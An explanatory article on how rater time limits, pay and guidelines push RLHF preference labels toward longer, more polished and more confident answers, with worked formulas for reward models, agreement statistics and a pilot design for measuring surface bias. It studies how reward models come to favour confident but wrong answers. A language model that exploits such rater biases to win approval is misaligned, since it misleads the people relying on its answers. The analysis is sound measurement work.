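# How annotation conditions push preference raters toward length, polish and confident tone

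## How preference labels are collected and used

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. AI developers collect large numbers of these labels, many of them from paid workers, and use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful for teaching qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact, because people can often pick the better of two answers even when they could not write a good one themselves.

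The people who judge the answers are called raters, labelers or annotators. A label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. One rater may check the facts in both answers, while another picks whichever is longer, tidier or more confident in tone. Their labels look the same, and a model learns from both in the same way. How often raters do one or the other depends in part on their working conditions, such as how much time they have and how the project pays them.

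### One item, from prompt to label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early, detailed account of the whole process. The team at OpenAI turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 more prompts without human labels, using the second model to score its answers.

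Raters' habits affect the labels at the ranking step. Suppose the prompt asks whether the Battle of New Orleans took place before or after the signing of the treaty that ended the War of 1812. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the developer can run it twice on the same prompt and get two different answers. One is short: "After. Negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814, and the battle took place on 8 January 1815." The other opens with a firm "Before", has a heading and several bullet points, and runs to about 150 words. It claims that Andrew Jackson's victory convinced the British government that it could not win, and that its negotiators signed at Ghent the following month.

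The short answer is correct. The long one gives the right date for the battle but the wrong date for the signing, and its story is more satisfying. A surface cue is a feature that a rater can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting, fluency or a confident tone. The long answer does at least as well as the short one on all of these.

To judge more accurately than the cues allow, the rater has to find out when the negotiators signed the treaty. The verification burden is the time and effort a rater needs to find out whether an answer is correct. Here, a historian of the period would need almost none. Anyone else would need perhaps two minutes with a search engine, and a hasty search can mislead. The United States ratified the treaty in February 1815, so a rater who looks up when the war ended may find that month and think it confirms the long answer.

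A rater who prefers the longer answer has not necessarily made a mistake, because the extra length can be useful. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, gives a toy pair in which one answer names Paris as the capital of France and the other adds how long it has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The sample rater prefers the second. Many readers would agree, though the added date is one more claim to check. In the New Orleans case, a longer correct answer might explain that the armies fought without knowing of the treaty because news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. A rater who chose that over the bare dates would be rewarding useful information. The preference becomes a problem when raters favor longer answers whether or not the added text is true.

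Rating interfaces vary. An early Anthropic interface, reproduced in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the conversation so far with two candidate replies at the bottom, and has room for notes and an overall rating of the conversation. Raters compared the replies on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, does allow ties. In other products, users can only give a single answer a thumbs up or down.

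Most of this detail disappears before training. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to reduce the scale to a binary record of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The record is the same whether a rater slightly preferred the long account of New Orleans or found it far superior, and whether the rater spent ten seconds or three minutes on the item. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only that the answer was better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

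### From labels to a trained model

The model that learns to predict raters' choices is the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

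Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers to the same prompt. Each answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from known labels and adjusting the scores to make those labels more likely. Suppose that early in training the reward model scores the short New Orleans answer 0.8 points above the long one, which implies a 69% chance that a rater will choose the short answer. The rater instead chooses the long answer, which the model gave a 31% chance. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.17, and training reduces it by raising the long answer's score and lowering the short one's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the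 probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.69 here and would have been 0.31 if the rater had chosen the short answer.

With many labels, the fitted scores come to reflect how often raters choose each kind of answer. If 70 of 100 raters choose the long answer, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points in its favour. The gap is the same whether or not those 70 raters checked the facts.

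A single biased label does little harm. But the reward model is a neural network that has to score answers it has never seen, so it learns whatever features predict raters' choices across the whole dataset. If long and confident answers win often enough, length and confidence themselves become useful predictors. Lambert's lecture describes the score as a single number that combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the rater's culture and the influence of how the question was framed.

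Finally, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as the reward model's score plus a regularising term, often a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Raters take no part in this stage, but a bias towards length in their labels now affects answers to prompts they never saw. Lambert considers a bias towards wordy or heavily formatted answers easier to detect and correct during training than, say, flattery of the user. To correct it afterwards, developers still have to decide how much of the raters' preference for length was justified, which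 they cannot determine from the labels alone.

### What agreement between raters measures

Projects commonly judge the quality of their labels by giving the same items to two or more raters and counting how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

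$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and the rate expected by chance is 50%, their kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is equal to chance.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement between raters, but not for biases they share. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers without reading for content, and each independently picks the longer answer 90% of the time. They will agree on about 82 pairs, 81 where both pick the longer answer and one where both pick the shorter. The software shuffles the answers, so each rater chooses "left" and "right" about equally often and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then 0.64, which is substantial by a common rule of thumb. If the longer answer is correct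 in 60 of the pairs, each rater picks the correct answer in about 58 of the 100, little better than the 50 expected from guessing.

An auditor can expose this by recoding the choices from "left" and "right" to "longer" and "shorter". Chance agreement then rises to 82% and kappa drops to zero, because the two raters agree no more often than their shared preference for length would produce. Few real raters are this careless, but the error generally goes in the same direction. To learn whether raters are accurate, a project needs gold items, whose correct labels it knows in advance.

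Adding raters does not help either. Casper and colleagues note that the usual formal model of RLHF treats feedback as a function of the person, the example and random noise. Random noise cancels out as labels accumulate, but Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and correlated mistakes do not cancel out. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if the look of the long answer gives each of them a 60% chance of choosing the wrong one, the majority will be wrong equally often.

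Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. In a preliminary test, raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This was reasonable evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of its own contractors, but the test could not have detected a taste that both groups shared. Ouyang and colleagues also had evidence beyond preferences, since they found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come from the supplied text.

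### Human labels in 2026

Programs and language models now do some of this work in place of human raters. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or code that must pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly or build preference pairs automatically. Language models also rate responses, at much lower cost than humans. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows what balance of human and AI judgments those companies use.

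Those companies still use human preferences. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks for which the company engages workers through data platforms. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the data used in the later stages of training, but gives no amounts. Google also sells preference tuning to customers, who can tune Gemini models on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to define.

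Using automatic checks for questions with an answer key probably makes the raters' task harder on average. Raters are left with more of the items where quality is a matter of taste, or where a long piece of prose contains a factual claim that no program can test.

### The conditions a project manager sets

Much of what shapes a label is decided before rating begins. The developer typically buys labels from a specialist vendor, and the two agree on detailed instructions. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer uses the first weeks to calibrate and can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches than of later ones. Labs rarely publish their instructions. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later took them down, but Lambert has kept a copy online.

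Someone running such a project has six main choices to make, and each could change what happens to the New Orleans item:

- Who rates. A historian may know the date of the treaty, while a crowdworker has to look it up.
- How long they have. Thirty seconds is enough to read both answers but not to check them.
- What they earn, and for what. Under a piece rate, a fixed payment per completed item, two minutes of searching are two minutes without pay.
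- Which guidelines they follow, and in particular whether a false statement outweighs everything else or is one fault among several.
- Which question they answer. The project can ask for a holistic preference, one overall choice between the two answers. It can also ask for decomposed judgments: separate ratings for accuracy and style, for instance, or a verdict on each factual claim.
- What help they get, such as a search tool, a source document or an AI system's critique of each answer.

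These choices interact. A search tool is of little use to a rater who has thirty seconds to decide, and raters may not use a generous time limit if their pay rewards speed. When a project changes its raters, pay and guidelines together and the labels improve, nobody can tell which change produced the improvement.

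## Why a rater checks an answer or judges by its look

A rater with a search engine and no deadline may still decide that looking up the Treaty of Ghent is not worth the trouble. The decision depends on what the rater gains from a correct label and how much time and effort the check takes.

### The price of a check

Let B be what a correct label is worth to the rater, compared with a wrong one. B may be a bonus, but it also covers the chance of keeping the job and the satisfaction of getting the item right. Let t be the extra minutes that checking takes, and w what a minute earns the rater on other items. The rater gains from checking when

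$$B \times (p_{\text{check}} - p_{\text{look}}) > w \times t$$

Here p_check is the rater's chance of choosing the correct answer after a check, and p_look is the chance without one. The right-hand side is the verification cost, which is the verification burden expressed in money.

Suppose an item pays $1 and takes two minutes without checking, so the rater earns 50 cents a minute. Checking adds eight minutes, in which the rater could have earned $4, and raises accuracy from 55% to 85%. Checking is worthwhile only if B, the extra value to the rater of a correct judgment over an incorrect one, exceeds $4 ÷ 0.30, or about $13, which is 13 times the pay for the item.

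A project can pay a bonus for correctness only on items where it knows the correct label. If it audits 5% of items, and raters can't tell which, a $13 bonus adds about 67 cents to the expected value of a correct label. Matching the effect of $13 on every item would take a bonus of about $267. Making the check quicker is far cheaper. If it takes one minute instead of eight, the verification cost falls to 50 cents, and the bonus needed falls to about $1.67 on every item, or $33 with 5% audits.

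These figures assume that the rater's other work earns no such bonus. Suppose the project pays the bonus for every correct label and lets raters take as many items as they like. In ten minutes, a rater can check one item and expect 0.85 correct labels, or skim five items and expect 2.75. Skimming earns the rater more however large the bonus is, because a larger bonus also raises w. Giving each rater a fixed batch of items restores the $13 threshold, as long as the time saved goes to other work at 50 cents a minute.

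Raters also have to guess the two accuracy figures. A rater who believes that the better-looking answer is correct 80% of the time expects a check to add only five points, and needs $80 to bother checking. Without feedback, that rater is unlikely to discover that the true figure is 55%. Always picking the more polished answer also makes the errors systematic, because every mistake falls on a pair like the New Orleans one, where the polished answer is wrong.

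### Heuristic and systematic processing

Psychologists who study persuasion have described a similar trade-off. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, distinguished two ways of judging a message. Readers who process it systematically assess its arguments, while those who process it heuristically apply a simple rule, such as trusting experts or agreeing with people they like. The rule saves effort but is less reliable. Chaiken proposed that people process systematically when they care more about being right than about saving effort, which is close to the inequality above with effort in place of money.

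To test this, Chaiken had 207 undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position, such as moving to a trimester system. The administrator gave either six arguments or two, after either praising undergraduates or insulting them. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to get it right, while others expected to discuss a different one. Students who expected the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference to them. Among students who expected a different topic, the likable administrator shifted opinions by 2.6 points on a 15-point scale and the unlikable one by 1.2, while the number of arguments had no significant effect.

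The contrast between the groups is weaker than it sounds, because direct tests of whether the stakes changed either effect fell well short of significance. Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students, gave clearer support. It compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable speaker. Among students who read that the trimester system might start several years later, the likable speaker's one argument shifted opinion by 4.7 points and the unlikable speaker's five shifted it by 2.2. Among those who read that it might start soon, the five arguments shifted opinion slightly more, though that difference could easily be chance.

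Chaiken treated the number of arguments as part of the content, but Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1984 that it can also work as a surface cue. According to Wood, Kallgren and Preisler's *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985), readers in that experiment who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* similarly summarizes the research of this period as showing that more arguments help persuade readers with little at stake, while the effect on involved readers depends on the quality of the arguments. Its own experiment also compared nine arguments with three, and raised the stakes for some students by letting them vote on their final examination questions. The number of arguments had no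 significant effect in either group, possibly because the mention of an examination made everyone diligent.

The findings of Chaiken and of Petty and Cacioppo are compatible. A careful reader has good reason to find six sound arguments more persuasive than two, because they are better evidence, while a reader following a simple rule responds only to the number of arguments.

Wood and colleagues came closest to testing a padded answer. They gave 120 students three arguments against preserving the environment, in either short versions of about 80 words each or long versions of about 160 words each that contained essentially the same information. The arguments were either strong, with support from credible sources, or weak. One to two weeks earlier, the students had listed what they knew about the subject and what they had done about it. Among those who had listed the least, the long versions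 were more persuasive by about 1.5 points on a 15-point scale. Among those who had listed the most, length made almost no difference, and strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones.

This suggests that knowledge protects readers against padding. But Wood and colleagues measured knowledge instead of assigning it, so the students who listed more may also have cared more, and the overall test of whether knowledge changed the effect of length was not significant. When asked about the message itself, even the students who knew least rated the strong arguments as much more valid than the weak ones, so they had noticed the difference even though their opinions did not reflect it. This is useful to know when designing a rating question.

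None of these students could look anything up, and the experiments measured their agreement with a single message. A rater instead compares two answers, one of which may be factually wrong. The studies are therefore better evidence for how stakes and knowledge affect what people pay attention to than for how much they would change preference labels.

### Confidence and "good enough" answers

A confident tone can mislead a rater even when the rater is trying to be accurate. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference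 for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the work, reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the direction equally often, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, students believed that the overconfident adviser had made more correct calls. In the inequality, a confident tone raises the rater's estimate of p_look, so a check seems to add little. A firm "Before" at the top of the New Orleans answer can therefore persuade the rater and make a search seem unnecessary.

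It is unclear whether thoughtful people resist the pull of a confident tone. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. But in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and found that people who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. That reversal disappeared when the context suggested that certainty was possible. The date of a treaty can be known for certain, so reflective raters may be more suspicious of a bold stock forecast than of a bold historical claim.

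Many raters will do something between a full check and none, which survey researchers call satisficing. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that when the best answer to a survey question would take substantial mental effort, some respondents settle for a satisfactory one. They may search their memories incompletely or with a bias, or not search at all. In rating, satisficing ranges from checking only one claim to clicking without reading.

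A rater who checks only part of an answer may still choose by appearance. Both New Orleans answers may give 8 January 1815 as the date of the battle. A rater who looks up only that date will find it correct, conclude that both answers are accurate, and choose the one with the headings and the better story. The rater has spent time checking and may feel careful, but the label is the same as it would have been without the check.

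### Where careful raters still go wrong

Incentives explain only part of why raters rely on surface cues. Even when B is large, motivated raters still make mistakes, for reasons the inequality only partly captures.

In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression of an answer colours judgments of its separate qualities. Chaiken's students rated the administrator who praised undergraduates as more expert, trustworthy and unbiased, although praising students does not show knowledge of trimesters. Wood and colleagues found that students tended slightly to judge the speaker more expert when the message was long. Raising the stakes does not necessarily remove such impressions. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), readers with an unimportant task simply followed the source's credibility. When the task was important and the message was clear, they relied on its content.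 When the task was important but the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility could bias their careful reading. A rater who finds a confusing search result may likewise interpret it in favour of the answer that already looked better.

Raters may also lack the knowledge to check an answer, which effort alone cannot supply. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, compare readers to students taking a multiple-choice exam. Students who do not know the material, or do not care, fall back on rules such as "a" seldom being the correct answer. Studying hard improves a student's odds of being right but does not guarantee it. Similarly, two raters who judge answers by their look can give the same labels for different reasons, one because they lack the knowledge to check and the other because they lack the motivation. A bonus will help only the second rater.

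Sometimes a rater cannot open the document that an answer summarises. Checking then cannot raise accuracy, and no bonus can make it worthwhile. A check can even mislead the rater, as when a hasty search turns up February 1815 and seems to confirm the long New Orleans answer.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, object to the two-mode theory itself. In their view, arguments and cues are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from them by the same process. The cost-benefit account can hold even if they are right, because it requires only that some evidence takes more effort to obtain. It is harder for that account to explain a finding they cite, that people with a strong preference for certainty relied more on a source's expertise when the topic mattered to them. Higher stakes might therefore lead some raters to look more closely at the cues.

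### What to expect from time, pay, expertise and aids

Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) say that careful thinking requires both motivation and ability, including enough knowledge and time. The inequality makes this more specific, as the invented cases below illustrate. If the project audits every item, checking is worthwhile when the value of a correct label is above the figure in the last column.

| Case | Value of a minute | Extra minutes | Gain in accuracy | B must exceed |
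|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.50 | 8 | 30 points | $13.33 |
| Time limit leaves room for only a hasty check | $0.50 | 2 | 5 points | $20.00 |
| Piece rate doubles to $2 an item | $1.00 | 8 | 30 points | $26.67 |
| Specialist works faster but earns more elsewhere | $2.00 | 2 | 30 points | $13.33 |
| Relevant source appears beside the answers | $0.50 | 1 | 30 points | $1.67 |

A tight time limit should harm ratings most when raters would otherwise have checked the answers. Allowing more time should make little difference for raters who would not check anyway, unless they also have a reason to use the extra time.

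Raising a piece rate can discourage checking, because each minute spent on it then costs the rater more in lost earnings. But it may also raise B by making raters more anxious to keep a well-paid job, so the net effect is uncertain. Hourly pay brings w close to zero if no quota penalizes slow work, though the rater still needs a reason to make the effort.

Expertise should help most within the rater's own subject. A historian of the period may know the treaty date without searching, which raises p_look and reduces the need to check. On a chemistry question, the same historian is a non-specialist, but may be more confident than other non-specialists.

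Aids should help when they speed up checking or show the decisive evidence. If an aid supplies a verdict instead, the rater can accept it in seconds without looking at any evidence. Overall accuracy will still rise if the verdict is usually right, but on items where it is wrong, the rater may do worse than with no aid.

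## Measuring how much raters follow surface cues

A project can test whether its raters check answers or judge them by appearance by running a pilot with answer pairs where it already knows which answer is correct. In an aligned pair, the correct answer is the more polished one, and in a conflict pair, the wrong answer is, as in the New Orleans example. A rater who checks both answers will do equally well on both kinds of pair, while a rater who goes by appearance will do well on aligned pairs and badly on conflict pairs.

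### Building the pairs

The project needs questions that have one correct answer and take some effort to check. Each question has a correct answer and a wrong one, both written in a plain and a polished version. In the New Orleans case, the plain correct answer gives the two dates, and the polished one gives the same dates under a heading, with bullet points and some padding. Both wrong answers give the same false date for the signing. An aligned pair sets the polished correct answer against the plain wrong one, and a conflict pair sets the plain correct answer against the polished wrong one. Both pairs contain the same facts and the same error, so any difference in rater accuracy between the pairs beyond chance comes from the presentation. Wu and Aji used planted errors earlier, in the deliberately flawed answers that the next section covers.

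At least two specialists should determine the correct answers before the pilot starts, using sources and without a tight time limit. They should judge the claims before anyone adds the polish, so that style cannot sway them too. The project should drop any item they cannot agree on.

A language model can write the polished versions, but it may change more than the style. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one cue, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that cue. They compared the two rewrites, so that both texts contained the other changes the model tends to make. Tone needs a separate check. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which studies how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, asked people which of two texts making the same claim was more confident.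 A project can similarly ask a few people outside the pilot which version of an answer looks more polished, and have a specialist confirm that the rewriting did not change the facts.

The pilot should copy real working conditions, so the project mixes the test pairs into ordinary work at the usual pay and time limit. It puts the correct answer on the left or right at random and shows each rater only one pair per question. It then scores the aligned and conflict pairs separately.

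### Calculating the surface weight

The log-odds of a correct choice are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are zero at 50% and rise as accuracy rises. A simple model treats correctness and polish as two separate pulls on the rater:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}}{1-p_{\text{aligned}}} = c + s \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{conflict}}}{1-p_{\text{conflict}}} = c - s$$

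Here c is how strongly correctness influences raters' choices, and s, the surface weight, is how strongly polish does. The two influences favor the same response in aligned pairs and opposite responses in conflict pairs.

Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 92% of aligned pairs, where it is also the more polished one, and in 58% of conflict pairs, where it is the less polished one. The log-odds are 2.44 and 0.32. The effect of correctness, c, is half their sum, about 1.38, and the effect of polish, s, is half their difference, about 1.06. If polish had no effect, the same raters would be right about 80% of the time on both kinds of pair.

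Score gaps in the Bradley-Terry formula are also log-odds, so a reward model that fitted these labels would add 1.38 points for correctness and 1.06 for polish, about three quarters as much.

The model assumes that polish affects raters equally in both kinds of pair. A project can test this by adding pairs in which both answers are correct and only the polish differs. With a surface weight of 1.06, raters should choose the more polished answer about 74% of the time. A very different figure would mean that a single surface weight does not describe these raters well. Choosing the more polished answer is not an error in these pairs, so the results belong in a separate column from the errors.

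### Comparing two conditions

To test a change in working conditions, the project randomly assigns raters to the old or new condition and gives both groups the same pairs. The invented results below compare the current set-up with two possible changes.

| Condition | Aligned pairs correct | Conflict pairs correct | All pairs correct | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current set-up | 92% | 58% | 75% | 1.38 | 1.06 |
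| Longer time limit | 94% | 72% | 83% | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| Instruction to ignore formatting | 90% | 76% | 83% | 1.67 | 0.52 |

Both changes raise overall accuracy to 83%, but only the instruction reduces the surface weight by much. To judge whether a difference could be chance, the project needs the standard error of each s:

$$SE(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_a\,p_a(1-p_a)} + \frac{1}{n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)}}$$

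The subscripts stand for aligned and conflict pairs, and n is the number of judgments. With 400 judgments on each kind of pair, the standard error for the current set-up is about 0.11, and the 95% interval for s runs from 0.85 to 1.27. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The longer limit lowers s by 0.16, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.47, so it may have had no effect. The instruction lowers s by 0.54, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.82.

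These intervals treat every judgment as independent, so they will usually be too narrow when 20 raters each judge 20 pairs of each kind. A safer method is to draw whole raters and whole questions at random from the data, with replacement, recalculate s, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Even if judgments were independent, a project would need roughly 700 of each kind in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.3 from the current level.

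A project should report the two accuracy figures next to s, because s can stay high while polish changes fewer choices. Suppose that, under the longer limit, raters fully checked a third of the items and judged the rest as before. They would be right on about 95% of aligned pairs and 72% of conflict pairs, close to the figures in the table. The gap would shrink from 34 points to about 23, but most of the remaining errors would still favour the polished answer, so s would fall only to 0.97. A reward model would learn a better balance from these labels, mainly because c had risen.

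Researchers already test reward models in this way. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used RM-Bench to test two reward models they had trained. The benchmark's makers planted small errors in otherwise good answers and varied length and formatting separately. The model trained on English-language preferences chose correctly in 92.1% of pairs where style favoured the correct answer and 71.1% of pairs where it favoured the wrong one. The model trained on preferences in other languages scored 86.5% and 80.0%. The formulas above give the two models almost the same c, 1.68 and 1.62, but surface weights of 0.78 and 0.24. The two sets of labels also came from different vendors and covered different prompts, so the comparison does not show whether language, vendor or prompts made the difference.

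### Why correlation and agreement are poor substitutes

Counting how often raters choose the longer or more polished answer in ordinary work would take less work, but it is a poor measure of how much they follow surface cues, because good answers often look better too. If the correct answer is the more polished one in 80% of ordinary pairs, a rater who never made a mistake would choose the polished answer 80% of the time. Raters as accurate as those in the table's current set-up would choose it 82% of the time, although their surface weight is 1.06.

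Statistical adjustment does not solve this. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from a French government website where visitors compare models. Considered alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they controlled for other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when they also controlled for length and features of the language. They warn that length may reflect completeness, in which case controlling for it removes some real quality. The data also don't record which answer was correct, so no adjustment could control for correctness.

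A weak correlation with length can also mislead. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The better piece was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers chose the better piece about as often when it was slightly longer as when it was much longer, which might suggest that length made little difference.

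Yang and colleagues then regenerated the lower-quality pieces to make them longer than the better ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons that matched pairs they had judged before. Their preference for the better piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points with an interval from 11.3 to 41.1. On the log-odds scale, c is about 0.30 and s about 0.56, so length influenced their choices more than the intended difference in quality did. This is an upper estimate of the lawyers' bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. The researchers also labeled a piece "better" because they had asked the model for excellent work, which is a looser standard than a fact checked by specialists.

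Agreement between raters has the same weakness as correlation, even when the raters are less careless than in the earlier kappa example. If 80% of pairs are aligned, two raters from the current set-up will agree on about 78% of all pairs, with a kappa of 0.57. Two raters told to ignore formatting will have the same agreement and kappa, although their surface weight is half as large.

Filtering can raise agreement further without anyone checking more facts. Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per item, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped items where those three still differed widely. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.89. They attribute this high agreement to careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. An auditor cannot tell from this figure alone how much each contributed.

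### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the most direct experiment on tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and included a baseline with no such instruction. This produced 1,500 outputs.

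Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the outputs. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked whether each output contained particular kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and complex it was. The crowdworkers who marked errors earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

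| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the most. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, these rates imply that they missed at least 43% of the faulty cautious answers, 79% of the faulty baseline answers and 91% of the faulty assertive ones. Complex language had no such effect. The crowdworkers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex answers, while Hosking and colleagues found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

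Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with overall quality (0.68) than complexity did (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply strike people as more assertive. This is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is often persuasive.

In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the prompt lowered it much less. But other crowdworkers had marked the errors used in the estimate. If they missed many, the small effect of factual errors does not mean that raters noticed false statements and accepted them.

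The study has other limits. Hosking and colleagues acted as the experts although they knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Their 300 examples covered five versions of the instructions, or about 60 each, so the 24.6% probably represents fewer than 15 faulty answers. The cautious instruction also changed more than tone. It raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and although the comparison above leaves refusals out, the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. The results are good evidence that crowdworkers overlook errors in confident answers, but they do not isolate the surface weight. The models also date from 2023. Newer ones may make fewer errors, and those errors may be harder to spot.

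### What an attention check can detect

In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included distractors, which were responses the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the distractor below the other response more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random.

Raters can spot a distractor by noticing that a response about sloe gin is off topic, without knowing whether the recipe is right. A rater who reads every word but never looks anything up can therefore pass every check of this kind and still choose the wrong New Orleans answer. The crowdworkers also marked distractors as factually wrong more often than the same model's other outputs, although being off topic does not make a statement false. This resembles the halo effect, discussed in a later section.

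Attention checks are still useful for removing bots and people who do not read. To find out whether raters verify facts, a project needs conflict pairs among its gold items. If 80% of the gold items are aligned pairs, a rater who always picks the more polished answer will score 80% and may look like one of the better raters.

### Later experiments with newer models

More recent studies of parts of this pattern have mixed results. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about confident tone beyond English. Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, found that people were not generally drawn to exaggerated cues. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with human preference (−0.12)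 but a positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36). Raters may see through obvious padding when it adds nothing. But these pairs did not set a polished false answer against a plain true one, so the study doesn't show how the same people would have judged such a pair.

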